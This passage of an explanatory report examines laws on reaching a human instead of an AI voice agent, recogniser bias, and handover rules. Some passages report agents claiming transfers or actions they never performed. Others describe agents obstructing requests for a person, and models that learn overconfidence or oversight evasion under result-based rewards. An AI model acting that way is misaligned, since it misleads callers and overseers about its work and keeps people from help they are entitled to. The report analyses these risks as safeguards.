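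Enforcement would be tougher than in much of consumer law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that a breach of any of the new digital-fairness duties would be unfair in itself. Authorities should therefore not have to prove that the lack of a person to speak to changed what a customer bought or did. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) says each member state would have to set its maximum fine at 4 per cent or more of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. For a supplier with €500 million in annual turnover in one country, the maximum would be at least €20 million.

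The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, but only for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states (18 countries), together holding two-thirds of the EU's population. A streaming service might meet this test, but a national energy supplier never would, so the supplier's customers would rely on their national authority. They could also go to court, because the proposal keeps the existing right of consumers, organisations and competitors to bring claims, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

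Proof may matter more than the size of the fines. William Fry reports that courts and authorities could order traders to disclose how their interfaces are designed and what effect they have. On a voice line, the most revealing figure would be how many callers asked for a person and hung up before they reached one. A company that counts all such calls as "contained", meaning handled without a person, would have to explain why.

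Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Even if negotiators finished by the end of 2027, which would be quick, companies would not have to comply until the end of 2028.

### Financial services sold at a distance

People buying financial services already have a right to human intervention. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers make with companies remotely, such as online or by phone. The national laws implementing it had to apply from 19 June 2026. If the company uses online tools, such as a chatbot or automated advice, the customer can ask for a person before signing. Freshfields adds that the right continues after signing, but only "in justified cases".

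Suppose a customer is about to buy home insurance through an insurer's chatbot and asks whether the policy covers a flooded cellar. The chatbot only recites the definition of "water damage". The customer can then ask for a person, who must use the same language as the information the insurer has to provide before the sale. The directive does not require the chatbot to have failed first, so its trigger is simpler than the one proposed for the Digital Fairness Act. But it sets no answer time. It is also debatable whether a voice agent on a phone line counts as an online tool, for much the same reasons as under Article 25.

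The directive is strongest before a customer signs a contract, whereas The Brussels Times describes the right in the proposed Act as one for existing customers. A person who already has insurance and cannot get a claim explained might need to show a "justified case" under the directive and, under the proposed Act, that other means had failed.

The right to reach a person is probably narrower than news reports have suggested. Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) reported on 3 July that Irish consumers would be able to request a person when shopping over the phone. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (2026), published the same day, attributed a similar right for shoppers to new EU rules. The likely source is Directive 2023/2673, because its application date had passed two weeks earlier. If so,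 the right covers people buying insurance or opening a savings account, but people buying goods such as shoes must wait for the Digital Fairness Act.

### Answer times in Spain and California

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, requires companies to let customers speak to a person on request and bars them from relying on automated answering alone. Because a long wait would make this right much less useful, companies must also answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes. The law covers providers of basic services such as energy, water, telecoms and transport, as well as other companies with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in turnover. It took effect on 28 December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. Spain's consumer authorities enforce it.

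A rule that 95% of callers must reach a person within three minutes still allows long waits on busy days. If 2,000 customers ask for a person on the Monday after bills go out, the supplier can keep 100 of them waiting longer, and the percentage alone doesn't limit how much longer. If the supplier can average its results over several months, it could miss the three-minute limit for most of Monday's callers and still meet the target by answering more calls on time in quieter months. A regulator that wants to prevent this has to ask for hourly figures, or at least daily ones.

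California's AB 1609, which applies from 1 January 2027, is looser. When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect the call within 15 minutes or book a callback within one business day. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed only five minutes. The consumer advocate Elliott (2026) writes in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that other states are also passing laws on access to a person, so Americans elsewhere may get similar rights. He criticises the federal government for leaving some consumers stuck with AI chat.

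Raising the limit from five minutes to 15 lets companies build up a queue at lunchtime and clear it afterwards, without employing people who would be idle for the rest of the day. But a 15-minute wait takes up half of a caller's half-hour break. The words "good-faith effort" soften the rule further, because a company whose queue triples during a storm could miss the limit without breaking the law. A company that assigns two people to a line with hundreds of requests a day could hardly claim to be trying. To tell the two apart, an authority would need to see how many requests the company expected and how many staff it scheduled.

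A callback can suit both sides, since nobody has to wait on hold. But a customer who calls on Friday evening may not hear back until Monday, which is too late to report a stolen bank card, even if it is soon enough for a question about a tariff. Callbacks also resemble a common fraud in which a stranger calls and claims to be from the bank. The company can reduce that risk by giving the customer a short code when it books the callback and having its employee repeat the code at the start of the call.

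New York City's proposed rule of 20 October 2026 focuses on how customers ask for a person, which should take only a single button or command. A voice agent picks up on the first ring, so a time limit on "answering" the call has no effect unless it refers to a person. Even a limit that runs from the customer's request can be stretched if the agent first spends four minutes asking what the problem is and whether it can help. A single command also lets both the customer and the authority know when the 15-minute or three-minute limit began.

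| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What gives the customer the right | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 25 | Proposal | A request, when other means are not effective | No time in the published summaries |
| Directive 2023/2673 | National laws had to apply from 19 June 2026 | A request before a financial contract where the company uses online tools, or afterwards in justified cases | No fixed time |
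| Spain's Law 10/2025 | In force, with companies required to adapt by 28 December 2026 | A request | Three minutes for 95 per cent of calls |
| California's AB 1609 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | A request | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or a callback within one business day |
| New York City's proposed rule | Proposal | One button or command | Its central rule concerns the request |

The Digital Fairness Act could also weaken Spain's stronger right to reach a person. The directive it would replace is a maximum harmonisation measure, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so member states generally cannot set stricter rules in the same field. If the new regulation works the same way, a company could argue that EU law now determines when customers are entitled to a person and that Spain can no longer add a three-minute limit. Spain could reply that its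 law regulates service quality, not unfair selling. Legislators will need to settle this in the final wording.

### Are fixed answer times a good idea?

The obvious objection to a fixed time limit is that some calls are more urgent than others. Three minutes is a long wait for someone whose card a thief is using, but unnecessarily short for someone with a question about next year's tariff. A power cut can also raise calls from 200 an hour to 5,000, and no supplier can keep enough people on standby for that.

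Spain's rule allows for some of this by letting 5 per cent of calls take longer, and California's does so through good faith and the callback. Neither deals with the stolen card. A better rule would set the time limit according to the harm that waiting could do, with an immediate connection for lost cards and dangerous faults, and a callback for most billing questions. It would be harder to enforce, because companies would sort their own calls and have a reason to classify them as harmless. But they already sort calls to route them, and an authority could check a sample against the recordings.

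Answer-time targets may also make the conversations worse. A manager can meet a three-minute target by hiring more people or by getting existing staff to finish calls sooner. For example, the employee who takes over the payment-plan call might have five minutes instead of her usual eight. With three more minutes, she would have played the recording and heard "nineteen hundred". Instead she reads out the refusal, the caller rings again the next day, and the supplier records both calls as answered on time.

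The risk that a limit on answer times will make staff rush calls is a good reason to measure other things too, such as how many customers call back about the same problem within a week, but a weaker reason to have no limit. Contact centres rushed their staff long before any law required them to answer quickly, and without a limit a company can save money by making people wait until they give up.

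Companies buy voice agents largely to spend less on staff, and a right to a person takes back part of the saving. Companies can partly control how much, because customers who get what they need from the agent have less reason to ask for a person. A supplier whose agent often mishears numbers would pay more than a competitor with a reliable one, which gives suppliers a useful incentive to improve their agents. Some customers will ask for a person however good the agent is, and a right that depends on the request alone makes the company pay for them too. The proposed Digital Fairness Act avoids this by requiring that other means have failed first, but that condition leads to the arguments described above. Spain instead limits the burden on smaller companies by exempting many of them.

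The security objection deserves more attention than it usually gets. Fraudsters call mobile phone companies, pose as customers, and persuade staff to move the victim's number to a new SIM card so that they receive the codes the victim's bank sends by text message. If every caller whom the software turns away can insist on a person, fraudsters can too, and an employee with a queue and a three-minute target is easier to deceive.

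The right to speak to a person does not oblige that person to change anything without proof of identity. A company can connect the caller quickly and still refuse to replace a SIM card until the customer has confirmed the change in an app or shown identification in a shop. It can also delay risky changes for a day and notify the customer through another channel. Identity checks were the main obstacle in the failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined, so refusing to connect callers whom the software can't identify would shut out many honest customers with an unusual name or a bad line, as well as fraudsters. Those customers need somebody who can check their identity in another way and has the time to do it properly.

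Fixed limits on waiting times seem worth having for large companies, provided that the authority also checks what happens after somebody answers. California's 15 minutes is easier to justify as a maximum than as a target. The law would not stop a company that could connect most callers in two minutes from letting its average drift towards 15, though the company would have little reason to do so.

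### Charging extra for a person

If human service is expensive, a company might want to charge only the customers who use it, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Suppose a supplier has a million customers and takes 200,000 calls a year that need a person, each costing €6. If all customers share the cost, each pays €1.20 a year, even those who never call. The supplier could offer a cheaper tariff to people who are happy to deal only with software, and many would probably take it.

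A €6 fee for reaching a person would make the caller who asked for the payment plan pay to correct the supplier's mistake, because the supplier's software got the number wrong. The fee would also be more than 7 per cent of an €80 instalment, for someone who is already behind with the bills. People who find voice agents difficult to use, perhaps because of a speech impairment or an accent the recogniser handles badly, would pay more often than others for the same service. A supplier that earned money from human calls would also have less reason to fix the agent that caused them.

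EU law already limits what companies can charge customers for phoning them. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, customers who phone a company about an existing contract do not have to pay more than the basic rate, and in 2017 the Court of Justice held that this rate cannot exceed the cost of an ordinary call (case C-568/15). That rules out a premium-rate number for complaints. It is less clear whether the rule also bars a €6 "personal service fee" added to the next bill for speaking to a person. A court might well treat the fee as a way around the rule, since the customer would be paying more for the same phone call. A discount for customers who accept an automated service is harder to challenge, unless it leaves them with no way to reach a person.

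The GDPR is clearer about requests under Article 22, which organisations must handle free of charge unless they are manifestly unfounded or excessive. If Article 22 covers the refused payment plan, the supplier cannot charge the caller for having a person review it. The supplier could still charge for faster or more personal service on other matters, such as advice on choosing a heat pump. It could also let paying customers jump the queue, because a time limit only prevents other callers from waiting longer than that limit. That is tolerable if everyone else gets through within a few minutes, but much less so if the supplier cuts staff on the free line until the wait is close to 15 minutes.

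### Reaching someone who cannot change the decision

A company can meet every answer time in the table and still break Article 22 if the employee who answers can't change the decision. After the refusal, the caller asks to speak to a person, and an employee comes on the line two minutes later. Her screen shows "monthly income: €900" and "plan refused", but she can't edit either. She explains the 5 per cent rule, and when the caller says the income is wrong, she suggests writing to the complaints department.

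The caller has had human contact well within the Spanish limit. But if the refusal falls under Article 22 and the supplier relies on its contract with the customer, that contact is not enough, because the caller was entitled to human intervention. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the customer adds. An employee who can only read out the result doesn't meet that standard. Complying with the Digital Fairness Act would not excuse the supplier either, because the GDPR would prevail if the two conflicted, as Legal 500 notes.

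EU law uses the term "human intervention" for rights of different strength. Directive 2023/2673 gives customers a right to "human intervention", the same words as Article 22, but in a provision on explaining financial contracts. The person must be able to tell a customer what the policy covers and what happens if they stop paying, but the directive does not require that person to be able to reverse a refusal. The Consumer Credit Directive uses the term for the stronger right described earlier, under which the bank must review its decision. A bank that trains one team to provide "human intervention" under both directives could easily train it only for the weaker right.

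Article 22 does not require a live conversation, so a supplier may be able to comply by having a qualified employee review the case the next morning and write to the customer. The caller may spend the night worrying about being cut off, but the letter could grant the plan. The supplier could offer both a live conversation and a review by letting the employee who answers the phone correct the income figure and apply the rule again while the caller waits. If it doesn't want to give that power to everyone who answers calls, those employees should at least be able to suspend the refusal, stop any late fees and pass the case to someone who can decide it.

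## How a caller asks for a person

An employee can correct the refused caller's income only after the caller reaches her, which on an automated line means asking the voice agent for a person. The recogniser that transcribed "nineteen hundred" as "nine hundred" must also recognise "can I talk to someone?" Callers whom the software mishears are therefore more likely than others to need a person and to have trouble asking for one.

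To reach a person by asking, callers must know that they are talking to a machine and that a person is available. They must then say the request or enter it on the keypad, and the system must recognise it and act on it without arguing.

### Announcing the option

An eight- or nine-second greeting can tell callers what they need to know: "You're speaking to an automated assistant. To talk to a member of staff at any time, say 'person' or press star." The AI Act's disclosure duty already covers the first sentence. According to the National Law Review, California's AB 1609 similarly requires a disclosure if a reasonable person would otherwise likely be misled.

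Companies may worry that the second sentence will encourage callers to skip the agent, and some callers will. On a line that only takes meter readings, a company could reasonably save it for the first misunderstanding. On a line where the agent can refuse requests, callers should hear it in the greeting and again with any refusal, because a refusal gives them a reason to use it. AB 1609 requires a way out of the automated system only during business hours. At other times, the agent can say when staff will be back and offer to book a call.

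### Saying it or keying it

"Agent" is a poor command for reaching a person because the software may also be called an agent. The greeting should suggest one everyday word, but the system should also accept many other words and phrases, including complaints such as "is anybody there?"

| Language | Requests the system should accept |
|---|---|
| English | "a person", "someone real", "operator", "customer service" |
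| German | "Mitarbeiter", "ein Mensch", "mit jemandem sprechen" |
| French | "un conseiller", "une vraie personne", "parler à quelqu'un" |
| Spanish | "una persona", "un operador", "hablar con alguien" |
| Polish | "konsultant", "człowiek", "porozmawiać z kimś" |

A speech recogniser set to German may turn a Polish request for a person into German-looking nonsense. The supplier should therefore test these requests in the languages its customers speak, including those the service doesn't support.

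Very short requests can also be harder to recognise. In *Voice of India* (2026), a test of commercial recognisers on Indian languages, Amazon's system got 18.7 per cent of words wrong in utterances under two seconds and 10.5 per cent in those over five. Microsoft's showed nearly the same pattern. The study attributes this to the lack of context. "I'd like to speak to a person, please" gives the software more context than "person", but an annoyed caller will probably just say "person".

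The system can identify a key press without recognising speech, because each key sends its own pair of tones. The star key is a better choice than 0, which callers also need for account numbers. It has to work throughout the call, including while the agent is speaking or looking something up. In August 2024, the White House promised that the US consumer finance regulator would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person with a single button, but Elliott reports that no proposal ever appeared. A key can't replace the spoken request, because some callers are driving and others have trouble finding or pressing small keys.

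Callers should also be able to interrupt the agent. Saying "I want a person" should stop a 40-second explanation of the payment rules. For this to work, the software has to listen while it speaks, remove its own voice from the incoming sound, and classify what remains as a request, a cough or a polite "mm-hm". An agent that stops for every cough is irritating, but an unnecessary pause lasts only a second or two, while a missed request may leave the caller listening to the whole explanation.

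### Acting on the request

A language model instructed to resolve calls may treat a request for a person as another problem to resolve instead of transferring the call. It is safer to have a separate check that scans every transcript and key press and can start the handover itself, regardless of the model's next response. If the check detects only a possible request, the agent could say "I'll put you through to a colleague. Say 'carry on' if you'd rather stay with me", and connect the call unless the caller objects. The more usual question, "Did you say you wanted a person?", makes the handover depend on the software correctly recognising a second answer.

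A company will want the agent to try at least once to handle the call itself before transferring it. The proposed Digital Fairness Act may encourage this, because its right to a person applies only when other means have failed. One offer seems fair, such as "I can take your meter reading now, or put you through." The limit has to apply to the whole call, because otherwise the agent could make a new offer each time the topic changes. If the agent has already refused the caller's request, it should make no offer at all, since it has given its answer.

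The agent may ask what the call is about so that it can tell the employee. If the caller doesn't answer, the agent should connect the call anyway.

### Whom the software mishears

The best-known evidence is from 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial recognisers had roughly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for White speakers. Those systems are now old, but *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models and found that Black speakers still had the highest error rate with every one. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5 per cent of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.8 per cent of White speakers'. Everyone read from the same set of sentences, so vocabulary doesn't explain the gap. This model still had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine, which is why the paper recommends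 reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio between groups.

A larger speech recognition model can be less accurate for a particular accent. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 made errors on 19 per cent of words in Indian-accented English, compared with 13.2 per cent for the smaller Whisper-medium. About half of the larger model's errors were words that nobody had said. It transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Errors like this can also cause a voice service to miss a caller's request for a person.

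Background noise can also widen the gaps in error rates between accents. With moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate for Indian-accented speech rose from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent, while its rate for Canadian speech stayed at around 4 per cent.

A supplier cannot simply wait for recognisers to get better at accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English, and it narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. These figures describe the worst-served accents and include some old models, so a typical caller with a regional accent should fare better. The developers had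 little reason to notice the problem, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accent diversity.

The evidence on age is less consistent. A review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), concludes that recognisers tend to do worse with children and older adults. But in *Voice of India*, speakers aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those over 46, and *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found only small differences between age groups in one large set of recordings. Some of the differences may come from the data. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found the most errors among people aged 31 to 45 in the recordings that Ginjala and colleagues also used, and considers poorly balanced groups the likely explanation.

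Much less is known about impaired speech. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which word error rates were 15 to 34 per cent for older adults without cognitive impairment and 23 to 34 per cent for those with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. The ranges overlap, and these conditions affect speech differently from dysarthria, in which weak or poorly coordinated muscles slur speech. Neither Metzger and colleagues nor Ginjala and colleagues report results for speakers with speech impairments. A supplier that wants to know how well its line works for these speakers will have to recruit some to test it.

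The supplier should directly measure how often callers in each group reach a person when they ask for one. Word error rate can't replace this measurement, because a system can get "please" and "speak" wrong and still recognize "person", or get every word right and still not act on the request.

### Why a second attempt may not help

Suppose the system recognises a request for a person with probability 0.95 on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, a caller's first two attempts both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. With a recognition probability of 0.80, the figure is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 per cent. If 2,000 callers a day ask for a person, both attempts fail for 5 of them in the first case and 80 in the second.

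Both figures are too optimistic, because the second attempt comes from the same person, with the same accent, on the same bad line. Suppose that the system recognises 90 per cent of callers with probability 0.99 and the other 10 per cent with probability 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the share of callers who fail twice is now

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69 per cent.

That is about 34 callers a day instead of 5, and nearly all of them belong to the badly recognised tenth, who fail twice in 17 per cent of calls. After one failure, the chance of another is about one in three, compared with one in twenty if failures were independent. If the average recognition probability is 0.80 because three-quarters of callers have a probability of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, almost 11 per cent of all callers fail twice.

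In general, if *q* is a caller's chance of failing on a single attempt, the share of callers who fail twice is the square of the average *q* plus the variance of *q* between callers. A supplier that reports only the average leaves out the variance, which accounts for most of the double failures in the first example.

This calculation still assumes that each caller's own attempts are independent, but they probably aren't. People often respond to a misunderstanding by repeating the same words more slowly. In *Voice of India*, one recogniser had a word error rate of 27.6 per cent for slow speech and 24.8 per cent for speech at moderate speed.

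The star key helps because it fails for different reasons than a spoken request does. If it works 99 times in 100 for callers who have already failed twice, the number of stranded callers falls from 34 to fewer than one a day. Callers have to know about the key and be able to use it, so the agent should mention it after the first failure. The system should also hand over automatically rather than make callers keep repeating the request.

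### Callers who are deaf or cannot speak clearly

The star key lets someone with slurred speech reach a person, but that person still has to understand them. Deaf callers can't hear the greeting that mentions the key, so they need a text or video service that reaches the same staff, with the same powers. They also need to be able to find that service on the bill or website before they call.

Some deaf people phone through a relay service. They type or sign, and an operator speaks to the company and passes on the reply. A voice agent can mistake the pauses for an abandoned call and repeat itself or hang up. People who stammer or speak through a communication device can have the same problem. The agent should give such callers more time, and where it can tell that a call comes through a relay, it should offer a member of staff immediately. The supplier could also let customers record their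 needs once, so that they don't have to explain them on every call. An app can't replace the phone line, because some blind customers may find the phone much easier.

The main EU law is the European Accessibility Act (Directive 2019/882), which has applied since June 2025. It covers consumer banking, telecoms, online sales and parts of passenger transport, but exempts very small service companies. Under its general criteria, a service that requires vocal input must offer at least one way to use it without the voice. A bank line that accepts only speech seems to conflict with this requirement. The Act's only explicit requirement for call centres is that those offering support give information about accessibility in accessible ways. The Act also allows companies to argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden.

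The energy supplier has to make its online sales process accessible, but the Act probably doesn't cover its phone line for existing customers. The EU's separate directive for public bodies covers websites and apps, so it leaves out the city council's benefits hotline. EU procurement law partly makes up for this, because a council buying a system for the public to use must normally include accessibility in the specification. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to meet the EU's accessibility requirements. National disability law may go further.

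### Lines that keep callers away from people

Elliott describes the case of Amy Pollick, who turned to PayPal after hackers emptied her account. The company's automated assistant said it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times, and she never reached anyone that way. Pollick was using a text chat, so she could see that the assistant was repeating itself. A caller who hears "I can connect you to a colleague, would you like that?" for the third time may think the system has misheard.

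Such a loop can be deliberate or a fault. In the tests described earlier, some agents announced actions they had never carried out, so an agent may also announce a transfer it never makes. The supplier can check for this in the log, where a transfer command should appear within seconds of the agent saying that it is putting someone through. The supplier should also check where the transfer leads, because one of Elliott's readers spends five to ten minutes on prompts to reach a person and usually gets voicemail.

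Other obstructive designs are easier to defend as ordinary scripting. An agent can list "billing, meter readings or moving house" as if these were the only options, or accept a request for a person only if the caller uses a word it never mentions. Another of Elliott's readers types "representative" several times and usually gets through. AB 1609 would make such secret commands hard to defend, because it requires a straightforward feature, such as a "commonly understood voice command".

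In the EU, Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces designed in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but only for online platforms, whereas Article 10 would bind any trader with an online interface. The proposal also adds a blacklist of designs that are always unfair. They include shaming people for their choice and making a choice onerous to change, according to William Fry, and giving the impression that the highlighted option is the only one, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Applied to a voice agent, the rules might work like this:

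| What the caller hears | Closest rule in the proposal |
|---|---|
| "I'm connecting you now", followed by the main menu | General ban on deceptive interfaces |
| "You can choose billing, readings or moving house" | Blacklist: false impression that there is no other option |
| "I'm sorry you don't want my help" | Blacklist: shaming |
| Six questions before a handover | Blacklist: onerous steps to change a choice |

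The published examples mostly concern sales, so some do not closely match requests for a person. The proposal would let the Commission update the blacklist itself, so it could add designs aimed specifically at callers who make such requests.

The ban explicitly includes spoken interfaces, so it would cover a voice agent inside a supplier's app. Whether it also covers an ordinary phone line depends on the word "online". The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the new law uses the same definition, a voice agent would qualify on any network because it is software. A supplier could reply that this reading makes the word "online" meaningless.

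Article 29 may matter more for phone lines. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe it as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the Act's digital-fairness duties. Article 25's duty to provide human contact appears to be one of these. If that duty covers phone calls, Article 29 would bar a supplier from nominally offering human contact while keeping callers in an automated loop, even if the phone line isn't an online interface.

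Authorities can sometimes act without waiting for the new Act. The current Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to phone calls and requires authorities assessing whether a practice is aggressive to consider onerous barriers to using contractual rights, including the right to cancel. The proposal keeps the rules on aggressive practices and, as Sibony and colleagues note, makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A customer who phones to cancel her broadband, asks for a person four times and keeps paying because the loop made her give up has made such a decision.

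## When the system should hand over without being asked

The caller with €1,900 a month is unlikely to ask for a person, because nothing in the call suggests a need for one. The agent processed the request, applied a rule and refused it. Keys and voice commands help callers who know that something has gone wrong, but this caller doesn't know that the supplier's system has the figure as €900. Many people would assume the company has its facts right and look for another way to pay.

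Some callers have good reason to speak to a person but don't ask. A caller taking instructions from a fraudster on a second phone wants the payment to go through. A caller who smells gas may read out an account number because the automated agent asked for it. The service therefore needs its own rules for when to bring in staff.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of control anticipatory. Before the system acts, people decide which events will bring someone in, such as hitting a tripwire or crossing an uncertainty threshold, and they revise that list after seeing what happened. The paper's argument is philosophical and it reports no trials, but the approach suits a phone line, where nobody can follow thousands of calls at once.

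If the supplier writes "hand over if you are unsure" into the agent's instructions, a handover becomes more likely but is not guaranteed, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They propose a check outside the agent that sees every step so far and the next one the agent proposes, and can stop that next step. Their paper is also conceptual, with no results.

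### Low confidence

A speech recogniser can attach a confidence score to each word, and a language model can give an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A low value is the most obvious reason to hand over, but some doubts don't affect the outcome. An instalment of €80 requires an income of at least €1,600, so confusion between 1,900 and 1,950 makes no difference to whether the plan passes, but confusion between 1,900 and 900 does. The system can apply the rule to both figures and, if the results differ, ask, "I heard nine hundred euros a month. Is that right?" Most people know their own income, so this question could resolve the doubt in a few seconds.

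When a doubt remains, the choice depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *E* the cost of an error, *H* the cost of a handover, and *e* the share of these cases that the employee would get wrong. If the agent keeps the call, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. If it hands over, the company pays *H* for certain and still faces an expected *eE* from the employee's own mistakes. Handing over is worthwhile when

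(1 − *p*)*E* > *H* + *eE*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *e* − *H*/*E*.

Suppose a handover costs €6 and employees get 5 per cent of cases wrong. For an error that costs €40, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80, so the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 80 per cent. For an error that costs €600, the threshold rises to 0.94. It cannot exceed 0.95 at this employee error rate, because above that the agent is right more often than the employee who would replace it.

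*E* is the hardest number to set. A supplier might count only its own loss from a wrong refusal, say €8 for handling a second call. The threshold then falls to 0.20, and the agent does not hand over calls that it has probably got wrong. The supplier should also count the late fees and the risk of disconnection, which fall on the caller.

The other two costs also vary. Staff receive the difficult calls, and if they get 30 per cent of those wrong, the threshold for a €40 error drops to 0.55. If an employee only reads "nine hundred" off the screen, she repeats the agent's mistake and the €6 is wasted. *H* rises as more handovers lengthen the queue.

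### When stated confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true value of *p*, but the system has only the software's estimate. That estimate is *calibrated* if the agent is right in 90 per cent of the calls where the estimate is 0.90, in 70 per cent of those where it is 0.70, and so on.

Suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 75 per cent of the time. Its reported confidence is above both thresholds, so it keeps the call. If an error costs €40, keeping the call costs an average of €10, compared with €8 for a handover, and the supplier barely notices the difference. If an error costs €600, the average rises to €150, compared with €36 for a handover.

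The 2026 tests of voice agents described earlier show how often these systems complete a task, which limits how confident they should be. A calibrated agent with the average record in Meyer and colleagues' bank-card test would have stated a confidence of 0.63, and in the noisier τ-Voice calls no more than 0.38. Because both tests were deliberately difficult, a supplier can't use these values in its own handover rule. Some agents in both tests also reported actions they had never carried out, so any score that depends on an agent's account of its own success may be unreliable.

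Research on language models also gives reasons to expect overconfidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before the last stages of training, and much less closely afterwards. That model is old, but the incentive behind the problem may remain. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common benchmarks encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may also learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. An agent rewarded for every call it finishes without staff could learn to report high confidence.

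None of these works measured calibration on live customer calls, so a supplier has to do that itself. Staff can listen to a random sample of calls at each level of stated confidence, including calls that the agent kept, and record how often the agent was right. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 188 of 200 calls were correct, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 91 to 97 per cent, so the sample wouldn't show whether it was above or below the €600 threshold of 0.94. The supplier should also check groups of speakers separately, since a good average can hide overconfidence about accents that the recogniser handles badly, and repeat the checks whenever it changes the model.

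Even a calibrated confidence score can be useless for deciding when to hand over a call. An agent that is right in 85 per cent of calls and reports 0.85 every time is perfectly calibrated, but because its score never changes, the system can't use it to identify the calls that need a person.

### Repeated failure

The system can decide when to hand over by counting failed attempts, which doesn't require a confidence score. Two failed attempts at the same step are a sensible limit, because a caller the software has misunderstood once is much more likely than average to be misunderstood again. The count should carry over when the topic changes and when the caller rings back. Someone who failed the identity check at nine and tries again at ten should go straight to a person.

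A call can be failing even when no error is recorded. For example, a caller may rephrase a question and get the same answer again. Each reply looks fine in the log, and only the sequence shows that the caller isn't getting help. A correction from the caller, such as "No, I said *nineteen* hundred", is stronger evidence of a problem. If the system then corrects the figure and reads it back properly, the call can continue, but if the caller has to correct it a second time, the system should hand over to a person.

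### Refusals, danger, vulnerability and fraud

Some subjects should go to staff however confident the agent is.

A refusal is one case where the system should hand over without being asked, because a wrong refusal is easy to overlook. If the system grants a payment plan that the caller can't afford, the supplier will see the missed instalments in its accounts. But after a wrong refusal, the supplier sees only unpaid arrears, much as it would after a correct one.

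*Danger* requires the fastest response. If a caller reports a smell of gas, or says that the power is off and a relative depends on an electric breathing machine, the agent should connect them to the emergency line before checking their identity. A false alarm costs about €6, so a supplier can afford thousands of them to avoid missing one leak.

Baum and colleagues describe how rules set in advance can fail in specification, translation, compliance or inspection. In a rule for handing over calls about gas leaks, the supplier might forget to include carbon monoxide alarms. Its engineers might turn "reports a gas leak" into a search for the word "gas", which misses "there's a funny smell by the boiler". The agent might recognise the leak but carry on with the meter reading. If nobody listens to the calls that the rule missed, the other three faults remain.

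Callers in a vulnerable situation usually reveal it indirectly, for example by mentioning that their husband used to deal with the bills or that they have stopped heating the bedroom. A language model can pick up such remarks more reliably than a list of keywords, but it will also misread some. The agent should therefore ask whether the caller wants to speak to a person before transferring the call. A widow who only wants to change the name on the account may prefer to finish with the agent. The supplier should also avoid permanently recording her as vulnerable because of a passing remark.

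The warning sign of *fraud* is often a combination of ordinary requests. A customer changes the phone number on an account, and ten minutes later someone asks for a €300 credit balance to go to a new bank account. Kaptein and colleagues argue that permissions for single actions can't catch such a sequence, because the agent is allowed to take each step individually. The system should hold the payment and pass the call to trained staff. It shouldn't tell the caller that fraud is suspected, because that would show a fraudster which step triggered the check and insult an honest customer who has just moved house and changed banks.

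### Actions that are hard to undo

The supplier can require an employee's approval before an agent takes a step that is hard to reverse. Alternatively, it can let the agent act and then give the customer or staff time to reverse the result.

Under the threshold rule, a handover means that the employee replaces the agent, so her own error rate applies to every case she takes. If her approval is required instead, a wrong action goes through only when the agent is wrong *and* she misses it. If we ignore the correct actions she occasionally blocks, the expected cost is *H* + (1 − *p*)*eE*. With an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time and a €600 error, this comes to €6.60, compared with €12 if the agent acts alone. The threshold rule would have left this call with the agent, because 0.98 is above the threshold of 0.94.

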